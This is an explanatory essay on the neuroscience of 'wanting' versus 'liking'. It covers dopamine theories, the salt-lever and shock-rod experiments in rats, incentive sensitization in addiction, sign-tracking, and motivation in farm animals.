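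Multiplication could also reverse the sign if κ were negative, but it would reverse the order of preference too. For example, if three strengths of salt water have learned values of −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 gives 1, 2 and 3, so the rat now prefers the one it disliked most. Adding 4 instead gives 3, 2 and 1, so the mildest is still the best. Zhang and colleagues think addition is closer to what happens when a whole group of tastes changes from bad to good. They keep multiplication for ordinary cases, such as a food cue that becomes more attractive with hunger.

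Each appetite has its own κ. A sodium shortage raises κ for salt but leaves it at 1 for sugar, so the sugar lever did not become more attractive.

The formula shows that one extra term can account for the salt result without any mysterious process. It is weaker as an explanation, because nobody measured κ independently in the salt experiment, and Zhang and colleagues choose between the two versions according to whether the value changes sign. They also let one appetite sometimes carry over to cues for another, which makes the model harder to refute.

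In an earlier experiment with tones instead of levers, the same laboratory recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region of the brain. While the rats had enough sodium, these neurons fired strongly to the tone for sugar but not to the tone for salt. In the first test after sodium depletion, before the rats had tasted salt again, the neurons fired at least as much to the salt tone as to the sugar tone. This fits a sudden increase in the salt tone's value, but since a neuron can't fire less than zero times a second, the recordings can't show whether that value had been negative.

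### Is dopamine a teaching signal?

Many neuroscientists think that dopamine's main job is to help animals learn. On the best-known version of this view, dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Computer scientists use the same quantity to train programs by trial and error:

prediction error = reward now + γ × value expected next − value expected before

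Suppose a monkey expects no juice and gets a drop worth 1. The prediction error, which is the reward it got minus the reward it expected, is 1. Once the monkey has learned that a light always comes before the juice, it expects the juice, so the error when the juice arrives is 0. The error now occurs when the light comes on. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded this shift in the dopamine neurons of monkeys, which at first fired when the juice arrived and after training fired when the light came on.

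That shift counts against the theory that dopamine is pleasure, because the neurons often fell silent when the monkey tasted the juice. But it doesn't show whether dopamine is involved in learning or in "wanting". A light that predicts juice is both informative and attractive, and the neurons could be responding to either property.

The salt lever result is hard to explain with the simplest learning theory. In 2003 Samuel McClure, Nathaniel Daw and Read Montague proposed that incentive salience is the same thing as the value an animal has stored through prediction errors. If so, it can change only when the animal gets the reward again and finds it better or worse than expected. But the salt rats changed their behaviour before they got the salt again.

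Zhang and colleagues report a second test, in which rats learned a fixed sequence of a first cue, a second cue and then sugar. A prediction-error signal should be largest at the first cue, because that cue is the first sign that sugar is coming. "Liking" should be largest at the sugar. "Wanting" should peak at the second cue, just before the sugar, and the rats poked their noses into the sugar dish far more during that cue. Amphetamine and earlier sensitization to it each increased the firing of neurons in the ventral pallidum, mainly at the second cue. These were not dopamine neurons, so the result concerns how dopamine affects the circuit rather than what dopamine neurons themselves signal.

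Learning theorists can reply by including the state of the body in their models. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* gives a learning program a drive that measures how far the body is from balance, so that salt is worth more when sodium is low. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* also lets bodily state alter learned values, and treats the salt experiment as a good fit for incentive salience. These models bring the two views close together. The salt experiment refutes the claim that a cue's attraction is only a stored record of past rewards, but not the claim that dopamine helps form that record.

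Dopamine may well do both. The rats in the 1998 experiment learned a new dislike with almost no dopamine, so some learning about rewards can happen without it. Berridge and Robinson left open whether those rats could also have learned a new liking.

It is also unclear how much dopamine contributed to the salt result. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. The combination of salt lever and sodium shortage raised Fos by 1,700 per cent in the front part of the accumbens, where the hotspot lies, and by more than 450 per cent in the midbrain area where dopamine neurons begin. The shortage alone had smaller effects. But Fos can't show which activity caused the approach. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens left animals' appetite for salt unchanged, although shutting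 down the whole accumbens reduced their motivation for it. That study tested the appetite for salt itself, not the attraction of a cue, so it doesn't contradict the lever experiment, but it does mean that the κ for salt may depend on something other than dopamine.

### Or a signal about effort?

John Salamone and his colleagues argue instead that dopamine affects how hard an animal will work for a reward, not how attractive the reward is. In their maze experiments, rats normally climbed a barrier to reach a large amount of food, but when their dopamine was blocked, they settled for a smaller amount that they could reach without climbing. *Putting desire on a budget* adds that when food takes no effort to get, changing dopamine doesn't change which food rats prefer. If dopamine made preferred foods more attractive, one would expect changing it to affect that preference.

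The effort explanation fits the mice at the touchscreen at least as well as incentive salience does, because they worked less for the milk but drank just as much of it. It fits the amphetamine experiment less well. If amphetamine only made work seem easier, the rats should have worked harder with or without the cue. The rats that starved beside their food are also hard to explain this way, since eating food right in front of them takes very little effort, though with so little dopamine even chewing might seem like too much effort.

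The outcome matters little to the question of wanting and liking, because even if Salamone is right, how much an animal works depends on something other than how much it enjoys the reward.

### Does dopamine add to pleasure in people?

People can rate their own pleasure, and most of their ratings in dopamine studies agree with the animal work. Robinson and Berridge's 2024 review cites several experiments in which drugs that suppress dopamine reduced how much volunteers wanted rewards, including addictive drugs, but not how much they liked them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine and are often apathetic, still gave normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes.

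Some evidence suggests that dopamine causes liking as well as wanting. Cocaine and amphetamine raise dopamine and make people euphoric, and brain scans show activity in dopamine's target areas when people receive rewards they enjoy. But these drugs act on other brain chemicals too, and scans can't show which of the active areas cause the pleasure.

Wanting and liking are harder to separate in music. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, Ferreri and colleagues (2019) gave the same volunteers three treatments on different days: levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine; risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors; and a placebo. Levodopa increased both the pleasure they took in music and their motivation to obtain it, and risperidone reduced both. Because this was an experiment, the objection that brain scans show only correlations doesn't apply. Risperidone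 also blocks serotonin receptors, however, so its effects may not be due to dopamine alone. Much of the pleasure of a song may also lie in anticipating what comes next, where wanting and liking are difficult to rate separately. If so, this suggests that the clear split found with sugar on the tongue may not hold for every pleasure.

Even for taste, one measure suggests that dopamine affects "liking". Rats drink in bursts of licks, and researchers often treat longer bursts as a sign that a solution tastes better. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* (2024) reports that drugs that block one family of dopamine receptors shorten the bursts, much as diluting the sugar does. But burst length, like the amount a rat drinks, could partly reflect "wanting".

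A similar dispute has been resolved before. Linda Parker's laboratory had reported that a dopamine blocker gradually reduced "liking" reactions if the taste lasted for more than a few minutes. She and Berridge's group then repeated the work together and did not find the crucial result again. A sensible way to tackle the newer disagreement would be to score licking bursts and taste reactions in the same rats, using a method both sides had agreed on beforehand.

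## Can an animal be made to pursue what hurts it?

In most of the experiments described so far, the rats pursued food, drink or a cue for them. Even the salt, which they had hated, tasted good by the time they pursued it. A harder test is whether an animal will pursue something that keeps hurting it. Kent Berridge's laboratory has twice produced rats that do this, by stimulating part of the amygdala whenever the rats came close to an electrified rod.

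### The rod and the laser

Warlow and Berridge (2021), in *Incentive motivation*, describe the central amygdala, a small region deep in each side of the brain, as contributing to both fear and the pursuit of rewards. The experimenters stimulated it in rats with optogenetics, a technique for switching on neurons with light. They injected a virus carrying the gene for channelrhodopsin, a light-sensitive protein. Neurons that took up the gene made the protein, and blue light then made them fire. A laser supplied the light through thin fibres implanted just above the region. Control rats had the same surgery and light, but their virus lacked the gene, so the light did not make their neurons fire.

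In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) put each rat in a chamber 38 centimetres square with bedding on the floor. A nine-centimetre rod wrapped in electrified wire stuck out from one wall. Touching it gave a shock of 0.2 to 0.5 milliamps, and the rat usually pulled away within a tenth of a second. The rod took up less than 2 per cent of the floor, so it was easy to avoid. The laser came on whenever any part of the rat was within two centimetres of the rod and went off when the rat moved away. Each burst of stimulation typically lasted three to eight seconds, so it covered the whole encounter rather than only the shock.

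Control rats touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far from it as they could for the rest of the 20-minute session. Most also kicked bedding towards it, sometimes building a small mound. Rats do this to things that threaten them, and researchers call it defensive burying.

The stimulated rats kept going back to the rod, usually within seconds or minutes of a shock. They received an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. Between shocks they hovered over the rod and sniffed it. About two-thirds of them also nibbled or chewed it, often getting shocked on the mouth, tongue or teeth, and on the third day they spent an average of 81 seconds nibbling or chewing. No control rat ever chewed the rod. Yet the stimulated rats startled and pulled back at each shock, just as the controls did.

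Warlow and colleagues then placed an opaque box 13 centimetres high across the chamber, so that a rat had to climb over it to reach the rod. All five stimulated rats in this test climbed over it, about five times each, and took about three shocks on average. The five controls crossed at most once and took no shocks.

Some of the rats had also heard a particular sound, either a tone or white noise, whenever they were near the rod and the laser was on. In a different chamber with no rod, they could turn on this sound by poking their noses into a hole. The eight stimulated rats poked at least three times as often for it as for another familiar sound unrelated to the rod. The controls poked much less and did not clearly favour either sound.

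On the fourth day, the experimenters left the rod electrified but turned off the laser. Every stimulated rat touched the rod at least once, but after the first shock the chewing almost stopped. Seven of eight rats touched the rod less than half as often as they had the day before, and the group began to kick bedding at it.

### Which neurons are responsible?

Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment to find out which neurons produce the attraction. They used genetically altered rats in which the light affected only one type of neuron: those with D1 dopamine receptors, those with D2 dopamine receptors, or those that release CRF, a chemical messenger best known for its role in stress. In another group the light affected all types, as in 2020. To limit suffering, they ended a session once a rat had taken 20 shocks.

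These are the average numbers of shocks per session:

| Neurons stimulated | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4, laser off | Day 5, laser on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 16.1 | 12.3 | 13.3 | 3.0 | 11.2 |
| D1 only | 14.8 | 14.0 | 14.6 | 2.1 | 11.5 |
| None (controls) | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | few | few |

Over the first three days, both groups of attracted rats averaged about 14 shocks a session, compared with 1.75 for the controls. Several rats reached the limit of 20, which probably kept the averages down. Stimulating D1 neurons alone therefore made the rod about as attractive as stimulating every type did.

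The rats with D2 or CRF stimulation kicked bedding at the rod and then avoided it, much as the controls did. Only four rats had D2 stimulation, so that result is tentative. The CRF result is more informative, because *Corticotropin releasing factor (CRF) systems* (2022) reports that stimulating CRF neurons in the central amygdala or the nucleus accumbens doubled how hard rats would work for cocaine. So stimulating neurons that strengthen the pursuit of a reward doesn't necessarily make an animal pursue something harmful.

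When the laser was off, shocks fell to about 22 per cent of their earlier level in the rats with general stimulation and to under 15 per cent in the D1 rats. The rats with general stimulation still touched the rod slightly more than the controls did, but the D1 rats did not. Both groups returned to the rod when the laser came back on. The rod's attraction seems to have depended on what was happening in the brain at the time, as the salt lever's attraction depended on a shortage of sodium. If the rats had formed a habit of touching the rod, or learned that it was good, the attraction to the rod should have faded more slowly.

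Nguyen and Berridge also repeated the barrier test. In 20 minutes, rats with general stimulation made about 12 crossings that ended in a shock, D1 rats about 10 and controls 1.4. The controls also crossed nearly six times without touching the rod, so they were willing to climb but usually left the rod alone.

### Did the laser dull the pain?

The shocks may have stopped hurting much. This is a serious possibility because the central amygdala helps to control pain. *Pandora's Box* summarises a Duke University study in which activating a small set of central amygdala neurons with light instantly stopped pain in mice. *40 Hz light flickering alleviates chronic pain via adenosine signaling* (2026) describes a slower effect, in which injured mice became less sensitive to touch after another set of neurons there was stimulated for five to nine days. The rats at the rod took many shocks on the first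 day, so only fast pain relief could explain their behaviour.

The D1 result makes pain relief somewhat more plausible. Hogri, Teuchmann and colleagues (2022) traced a pathway in rats from the central amygdala to a brainstem area that distributes pain signals. The neurons in this pathway inhibit their targets, and most of them make the chemical somatostatin. Nguyen and Berridge note that somatostatin neurons in the central amygdala may also have D1 receptors. Stimulating D1 neurons might therefore have activated some of the neurons that suppress pain.

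Both shock-rod papers conclude that pain relief is not the main explanation, but some of their arguments are weaker than they look. Both note that the rats still flinched. A flinch shows that the shock registered, but a reflex is poor evidence of how bad it felt, just as licking in a decerebrate rat is poor evidence of pleasure.

They also point out that the rats began to avoid the rod almost as soon as the laser was off, as if they already knew that it hurt. But if the laser had been numbing them, turning it off would have brought the pain back, and they could have learned to avoid the rod from a shock or two. The attracted rats took two or three shocks that day, compared with about three for the controls on their first day.

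The experimenters also tested a dummy rod, which looked much like the real one and was paired with the laser but never gave a shock. In 2025, the rats with general or D1 stimulation touched it 18 to 20 times, no more than the controls, which touched it about 26 times. Nguyen and Berridge infer that the shocks helped to make the real rod attractive. But numbness would explain the number of touches about as well. A rat that felt no pain would treat the two rods alike, and the attracted rats touched the real rod no more often than the dummy. The comparison is rough because sessions with the real rod ended after 20 shocks.

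The chewing is harder to explain by numbness. In the 2020 experiment, the stimulated rats chewed the real rod but never the dummy, and a numb rat would have no reason to treat them differently. The rats might have been attacking the object that shocked them, since stimulating some of the central amygdala's connections makes mice bite. But an urge to attack would not explain why the rats worked to hear a sound associated with the rod.

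Warlow and colleagues also found that the same stimulation could make rats more afraid. With the laser on, they played a tone and then gave the rats an unavoidable shock through the floor. Later, when they played the tone without shocks, the stimulated rats froze for longer with the laser on than with it off. These rats also avoided a smell from the place where they had been shocked, even without the laser. If the stimulation had relieved pain, it should have made the rats less afraid, because the shocks would have hurt less.

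The fear test is the best evidence that the shocks still hurt, but the stimulation in that test affected neurons of all types, so it doesn't rule out that stimulating D1 neurons alone relieves pain. Warlow and colleagues acknowledge that some rats may have felt less pain in the mouth. Complete numbness seems unlikely, but the rod may have hurt the stimulated rats less than it hurt the controls.

### Were the rats working for the laser?

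The stimulation might itself have been rewarding. If so, the rats would have touched the rod to turn on the laser and put up with the shocks. To check, the experimenters let the rats turn on the laser without the rod or shocks, by touching an empty metal spout or, for some rats in 2025, by poking their noses into a hole.

Only 4 of the 19 shock-rod rats tested in 2020 worked reliably for the laser, and they were no more attracted to the rod than the others. In 2025, about 60 per cent of the rats with general or D1 stimulation worked for it, a few of them more than 1,000 times in a half-hour session. But others never did, and they took nearly as many shocks as the rats that worked for the laser:

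| Neurons stimulated | Rats that worked for the laser | Rats that did not |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 16.9 shocks | 14.5 shocks |
| D1 only | 17.1 shocks | 13.8 shocks |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but only seven rats with general stimulation and four with D1 stimulation did not work for the laser, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. On the fifth day the gap was wider in both groups but still not significant, at about 16 shocks to 10 with general stimulation and 15 to 9 with D1 stimulation. The laser's appeal probably added to the attraction in some rats, but it can't easily explain why a rat that would not poke its nose into a hole for the laser would take a dozen shocks for it.

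However, a rat that does not work for the laser in one test may still find it rewarding. Fraser, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption within the central nucleus* that their rats did work for central amygdala stimulation alone, licking empty bottles and poking their noses into a hole to get it. Some of Berridge's rats might also have worked for the laser in a different task.

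The dummy rod is stronger evidence here than it was for pain. A rat that wanted the laser could get it from the dummy without being hurt, so it should have touched the dummy more when the laser was working. The rats with general stimulation touched it 18 times both with and without the laser, and the D1 rats touched it 20 times with the laser and 19 without. The groups were small (7 and 12 rats), but there is no sign that the laser drew them to the dummy.

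The rats could have got the laser from the real rod without being shocked, by staying within two centimetres of it and not touching it. Nguyen and Berridge report that no rat took advantage of this. However, the attracted rats spent 33 to 44 per cent of the session that close, and each shock lasted only a moment, so most of their time with the laser on was free of shocks. Because they did not need to touch the rod, they probably did not accept the shocks in order to get the laser. But some of the shocks may have been accidental, since the rats stayed so close to the rod.

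### What does the rat "want"?

Both papers caution against concluding that these rats want to be hurt. Warlow and colleagues observed that the rats inspected the rod closely rather than throwing themselves onto it. Sometimes a rat seemed to hold its paw back for a moment, as though to avoid the shock, before its interest brought its paw or nose too close. Nguyen and Berridge think it more accurate to say that the rats "wanted" the rod as an attractive object, while the shocks may have remained unpleasant.

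The rod may have attracted these rats much as the sugar lever attracted the rats in the salt experiment. An AI that recorded only a rat's movements could say that the rat pursued the rod, but recording a preference for electric shocks would go beyond what the experiments show.

But the shocks seem to have contributed to the attraction, or the rats would have chewed the dummy too. Warlow and colleagues suggest that central amygdala stimulation creates strong "wanting" only when something else is already arousing the brain's motivational circuits. Sugar and cocaine can arouse them, and in the same study the laser made rats pursue whichever of the two it accompanied. A painful shock may also arouse them, while a wooden block or a harmless rod does not. On this account, the shock helps to activate the circuits and the stimulation directs the resulting "wanting" towards the rod. This guess fits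 the results, but neither experiment tested it directly.

The same stimulation also made rats more afraid of a tone that predicted a shock through the floor, and the guess has to account for this too. Warlow and colleagues point out that the rod's shocks came from one place and only when the rat touched it, while the floor shocks came from no particular place, were inescapable, and were stronger, at 0.75 milliamps. Any of these differences might determine whether the stimulation produces attraction or fear, and the experiments didn't test them separately.

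Pain can lead to attraction in very young rats without laser stimulation. Nguyen and Berridge cite a report that pups less than ten days old come to prefer a smell that experimenters have paired with shock. By three weeks, rats reliably learn to avoid such a smell. Nguyen and Berridge speculate that the adult brain might retain some of this capacity.

It is also uncertain why the rats worked for the sound. It had accompanied the laser as well as the rod and the shocks, so any of these could have made it attractive. In the 2025 experiment, D1 rats poked their noses into the holes about 35 times on the day they could earn the sound associated with the rod, and 17 times on the day they could earn a safe sound. But they used the hole that produced the sound no more than the one that did nothing, so the sound may have excited them without their learning how to get it. In the 2020 experiment, the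 rats did favour the hole that produced the sound, which is better evidence that they were working for it.

Nguyen and Berridge also tested the rats' response to smell. For 15 minutes, rats could move between a chamber that smelled like the place under the rod and one with a smell from their home cage. The D1 rats spent 571 seconds with the rod's smell and 329 with the other. Rats with general stimulation showed a similar preference, but it was not statistically significant. The attraction seems to have extended to things associated with the rod, as we would expect if it were incentive salience.

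### How much did the rats "like" the rod?

Warlow and colleagues say their experiment may be the strongest demonstration so far of "wanting" in the complete absence of "liking". But neither shock-rod experiment measured "liking" for the shock directly. Electric shocks have no measure of "liking" as well established as taste reactivity is for tastes, so the experimenters had to rely on the rats' flinches, their avoidance when the laser was off, and the fear test to infer that they did not "like" the shock.

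Other experiments with central amygdala stimulation give indirect support. Warlow and colleagues cite an earlier one in which it made rats pursue sugar more without increasing their "liking" reactions to the taste. Fraser and colleagues found that it made rats start drinking more often but rarely made each burst of licking longer. Burst length is an imperfect measure of how good a drink tastes to a rat, but by that measure the stimulation seldom improved the taste. The exception was alcohol that the experimenters had made bitter with quinine, which the rats licked in longer bursts. This is only a hint that the stimulation made something unpleasant easier to tolerate, but the bitter alcohol was the least attractive drink offered and so the most similar to the rod.

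The reduction in defensive burying is also ambiguous. On the first day of the 2025 study, the attracted rats spent about 13 seconds kicking bedding at the rod, compared with 129 seconds for the controls. Attraction might have replaced the urge to defend themselves, or the shocks might have bothered them less.

After the rats' last session with the rod, the experimenters measured Fos, a protein that marks brain activity. In the 2020 study, Fos in the midbrain area where many dopamine neurons originate was more than 400 per cent higher than in controls. This fits a "wanting" explanation, but neither team blocked dopamine to see whether the attraction would disappear. Fos also rose in parts of the accumbens and cortex that contain hedonic hotspots. Warlow and colleagues note that the accumbens site can promote pursuit without "liking", and Fos can't show whether the neurons there were promoting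 pursuit or producing "liking".

A more direct test would be to give rats shocks of several strengths, with the laser on and off, and have observers score the rats' faces for pain without knowing the shock strength or whether the laser was on. If the scores at each strength were the same with the laser on as with it off, it would be much harder to argue that the rats returned to the rod because it had stopped hurting.

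## How often do wanting and liking diverge outside such experiments?

Animals usually pursue what they like. The rats pursued the shock rod, which they did not like, because a laser was acting on their brains, and animals outside a laboratory rarely experience anything similar.

We have evolutionary reasons to expect animals to want roughly what they like. Food, warmth and mates helped an animal's ancestors to survive and breed, so natural selection would have favoured animals that both enjoyed these things and sought them. An animal that kept chasing useless things would have wasted time and energy, and one that enjoyed food but never looked for any would have starved.

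Bodily needs and learning also help keep wanting and liking aligned during an animal's life. Hunger makes food more attractive and increases "liking" reactions to it. When something turns out to be pleasant, the cues that came before it become attractive. *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in “Liking” and “Wanting”* describes this process as normally adaptive because it leads animals to food and sex.

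None of this guarantees that wanting matches liking, because selection depends on whether an animal eats and breeds, not on whether it enjoys each thing in proportion to the effort it makes to get it. The two are most likely to diverge when something acts on the dopamine system in a way the animal's ancestors rarely encountered. Addictive drugs are the obvious example, and *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction* quotes a description of them as inducing "a false signal of a fitness benefit". Excessive "wanting" may also be easier to produce than excessive pleasure. *Liking, wanting, and the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction* (2016) describes the brain systems behind "wanting" as large and robust, and those behind "liking" as smaller and fragile.

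### Incentive sensitization

Robinson and Berridge proposed the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction in 1993. In susceptible individuals, repeated doses of a drug with breaks between them cause sensitization, which amplifies "wanting" but not "liking". According to the theory, these individuals should therefore come to "want" the drug more and more, whether or not it gives them more pleasure, and should remain at risk of relapse long after withdrawal has ended.

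Learning directs the extra "wanting" towards the drug, because the drug and its cues are present when the dopamine system responds most. A sensitized system overreacts to drug cues, especially in places where the individual has taken the drug before, but it isn't overactive all the time. Stress or excitement can make the reaction stronger. Robinson and Berridge give the example of flight attendants who smoke and typically start to crave a cigarette only towards the end of a long flight.

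Rats also become more sensitized when they take cocaine in bursts, with pauses between them, than when they can take it continuously for six hours or more a day. Bursts are closer to how people use the drug. Even so, only 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted.

According to the theory, "wanting" grows in addiction, but "liking" need not fall. Some critics have assumed that it must, and Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking in moderate decline. They now cite a ten-year study of drinkers. Those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

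A drinker may enjoy every glass and still pursue alcohol out of proportion to that enjoyment. If the same happens in an animal, it will be much harder to notice than a rat returning to an electric shock, because a researcher who checked only whether the animal liked what it was pursuing would find that it did.

### Seeking that survives punishment

Researchers test for compulsive drug use in rats by giving them mild electric shocks for working to get the drug. Most rats cut back, but a minority carry on. In *Neurobehavioral Precursors of Compulsive Cocaine Seeking in Dual Frontostriatal Circuits*, researchers trained rats to work for cocaine over 15-minute periods, then began giving them foot shocks for doing so. They classed 18 per cent of the rats as highly compulsive, 41 per cent as intermediate and 41 per cent as low, based on how far the rats persisted.

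Rats seem to need long exposure to cocaine before they will keep seeking it despite punishment. According to *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories*, 20 per cent of rats kept responding for cocaine despite shocks after taking it for 100 days, but not after 40 days. In a different procedure, where seeking cocaine led to a shock instead of the drug on half of the trials, every rat with only a brief history of cocaine use stopped seeking it.

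These shares depend partly on how the experimenters trained the rats. *Random interval schedule of reinforcement influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats* compared rats that got cocaine after an unpredictable number of lever presses with rats that got it by pressing after an unpredictable wait. Rats trained with the wait were more resistant to punishment, and the males among them took more shocks and more cocaine.

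Rats will also put up with shocks for ordinary food. Jones, Paladino and colleagues (2023), in *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats*, shocked rats on a random third of trials. Some of the rats were working for cocaine and others for food pellets. These averages are from the fourth day of punishment, as a share of each rat's usual level:

| Reward | Males | Females |
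|---|---|---|
| Food (pellets earned per minute) | 79% | 59% |
| Cocaine (trials completed) | 58% | 52% |

Food seeking persisted at least as much as cocaine seeking, although the two measures differ and the rats working for food were mildly hungry. It would be odd to conclude that the rats no longer liked food. An animal may accept a shock because it very much likes what comes afterwards.

About one rat in five stayed strongly motivated under particular conditions, but that figure is not an estimate of how often wanting and liking diverge. To show that these rats' motivation exceeded their "liking", researchers would also have to measure "liking", which is difficult with cocaine because the drug goes straight into a vein and the rat has no taste to react to.

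### Could withdrawal or habit explain it?

An older theory holds that people start taking drugs for pleasure and keep taking them to escape the misery of withdrawal. If this is right, wanting and liking may not have diverged much, since the user seeks relief and presumably gets it.

Robinson and Berridge reply that if the distress of withdrawal drove addiction, relieving it should end the addiction, but people often relapse months after withdrawal is over. Cocaine is highly addictive even though its withdrawal symptoms can be modest and brief. They also question the role of CRF, the stress chemical that some versions of the theory hold responsible for the distress, because rats will seek out stimulation of CRF signals in parts of the brain. These replies show that addiction doesn't require withdrawal. Withdrawal could still matter a great deal to some users, and Robinson and Berridge think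 it can increase "wanting".

The other main rival explanation is habit, in which a situation automatically sets off an action even if the animal no longer values the result. A rat that presses a lever purely out of habit may neither "want" nor "like" what it gets, so its presses would be poor evidence of any preference. To detect habits, researchers make the reward less valuable and see whether the animal keeps working for it. *Shift from Goal-Directed to Habitual Cocaine Seeking after Prolonged Experience in Rats* (Zapata, Minney and Shippenberg, 2010) used a test of this kind and found that cocaine seeking becomes habitual after long experience.

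Jones and colleagues reduced the value of cocaine by giving rats a dose beforehand. The rats that had resisted the shocks tended to press out of habit when tested after the punishment sessions. But habitual pressing before the sessions did not predict which rats would resist, and some resistant rats were not acting out of habit. Habit may therefore help sustain compulsive seeking without being its original cause.

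Robinson and Berridge object that drug users have to improvise to find money and a dealer, which nobody can do by habit. In *Are cocaine-seeking "habits" necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?*, Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues (2017) made rats improvise to get cocaine. For four weeks, the rats had to solve a new puzzle each day, using a wheel, a lever and a hole for the nose, to reach a second lever that delivered the drug. They still increased their intake, became more motivated to get cocaine and went on taking it despite shocks. Their seeking depended on dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, not on dopamine in the part of the striatum that researchers usually associate with habits.

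The puzzle experiment, reported in a paper Terry Robinson co-wrote, is good evidence that rats can develop addiction-like behaviour without habitual seeking. It is weaker evidence that habit played no part in how they responded to shocks, which came when they pressed the lever that delivered cocaine. That lever worked the same way throughout, so pressing it could have become a habit even though solving the puzzles could not.

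The usual test for habit is also ambiguous. If a rat keeps working for a reward that has lost its value, it may be acting automatically, or a cue may still be making it "want" the reward.

### Rats that gnaw the lever

A cue can become surprisingly attractive without drugs. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) describes a procedure in which a lever slides into the cage for a few seconds and food pellets then drop into a dish, whatever the rat does. Some rats, called goal-trackers, go to the dish when the lever appears. Others, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and sniff, press or bite it. Still others switch between the two.

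Sign-trackers and goal-trackers learn equally well that the lever means food, but only sign-trackers release a large burst of dopamine when the lever appears. Blocking dopamine prevents rats from developing sign-tracking but leaves goal-tracking intact.

A sign-tracker eats the food when it arrives and, as far as anyone can tell, likes it. Its gnawing shows only that it is also attracted to the lever. In *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015) tested whether this attraction depends on the value of the food. They trained 48 rats with a lever and drops of sugar water, then let some of them drink sugar water in their home cages and injected those rats with lithium chloride to make them ill. When the lever next appeared, without any sugar water, these rats were as interested in it as before, though goal-trackers went to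 the dish less. When offered sugar water a few hours later, many of the rats that had been ill drank none.

In the salt experiment, a lever's attraction did change overnight, but those rats had developed a new bodily need, whereas these rats had learned something new about sugar while the lever was absent. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, a need changes κ and so affects every cue for salt. An illness in the home cage could leave the value stored with the lever unchanged.

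Morrison and colleagues measured how much the rats drank, not their taste reactions, although such illness usually makes rats gape at the taste. None of their rats was a pure sign-tracker, since all visited the dish to some extent. *Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer (PIT), instrumental outcome devaluation* cites contrary work by Derman and colleagues, in which sign-tracking did respond to a loss of value.

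A sign-tracker that gnaws the lever may be enjoying the cue as well as "wanting" it. In *Dopamine receptor sensitivity and Pavlovian conditioned approach*, male sign-trackers made more ultrasonic calls at around 50 kilohertz than goal-trackers did. Researchers often take these calls as a sign of positive feeling.

It is also unclear whether sign-tracking identifies the animals most likely to become addicted. Heck and colleagues cite several studies in which sign-trackers were more inclined to take drugs and more likely to relapse when exposed to a drug cue. But *Sign- and goal-tracking score does not correlate with addiction-like behavior* found no such relationship in rats that had taken cocaine for a long time.

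An unreliable cue can be more attractive than a reliable one. Rats approach and gnaw a lever more if food follows it only half the time than if food always follows it. This is hard to explain if a cue's attraction simply reflects the average reward, which is half as large when food comes half the time. The effect also appears in other species and can continue after the reward has become reliable. Robinson and Berridge add that uncertainty about food makes rats respond more strongly to amphetamine later, much as earlier exposure to the drug would.

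Heck and colleagues suggest that the extra attraction encourages animals to explore when rewards are unpredictable. Food in the wild is usually unpredictable, so this may be one of the most common ways for "wanting" to exceed "liking". A pet dog that gets table scraps on some evenings might beg more persistently than one that gets them every evening, without enjoying them more.

### People who can report both

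Like the cocaine users described earlier, who kept choosing a dose that they called worthless, opioid users in a study reported by Robinson and Berridge worked for a very low dose of morphine while insisting that it was a placebo. They did not work for a real placebo. In both cases, their behavior alone would suggest a preference that they denied having.

The ordinary medical treatment of Parkinson's disease provides some evidence. Unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or have behavioural addictions. But up to 45 per cent of patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating. Doctors prescribe these drugs to help with movement, so patients are unlikely to have sought them out because they were already prone to addiction.

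Other patients crave the dopamine medicine levodopa and take much more than their doctors prescribe. Some visit several neurologists to get extra prescriptions. They don't necessarily like the medicine more than other patients do. In one brain-imaging study, the patients whose brains released more dopamine after a dose reported wanting the drug more compulsively, but not liking it more. A rat's behaviour could suggest the same split, but patients can report both how much they want the drug and how much they like it.

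### Farms, homes and zoos

Captivity gives animals rewards and frustrations that their ancestors never met. *What do animals want?* (Franks, 2019) argues that what an animal wants can depend on how well it is faring, and that people can change its wants through breeding and housing. This makes it more plausible that wanting and liking diverge in kept animals, but strong motivation alone does not show that they do.

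Farmers ration feed for the parents of meat chickens, because birds with the genes for very fast growth become obese and unhealthy if they eat as much as they want. The rationed birds are hungry and extremely eager for food. If hunger increases "liking" in chickens as it does in rats, they probably also enjoy their feed a great deal. Unlimited feed would damage their health later, but that is a different problem from failing to enjoy it.

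The birds' pecking at empty feeders and other objects is a better candidate for a divergence. Hunger may have made the feeder attractive as a cue, as a shortage of sodium made the salt lever attractive. The birds might also be searching for food or reacting to frustration. Counts of pecks don't measure "liking", so any divergence here is inferred from rats. Researchers could start with chicks' reactions to bitter tastes, such as head shaking and beak wiping, but they would also need a sign that a bird finds something pleasant.

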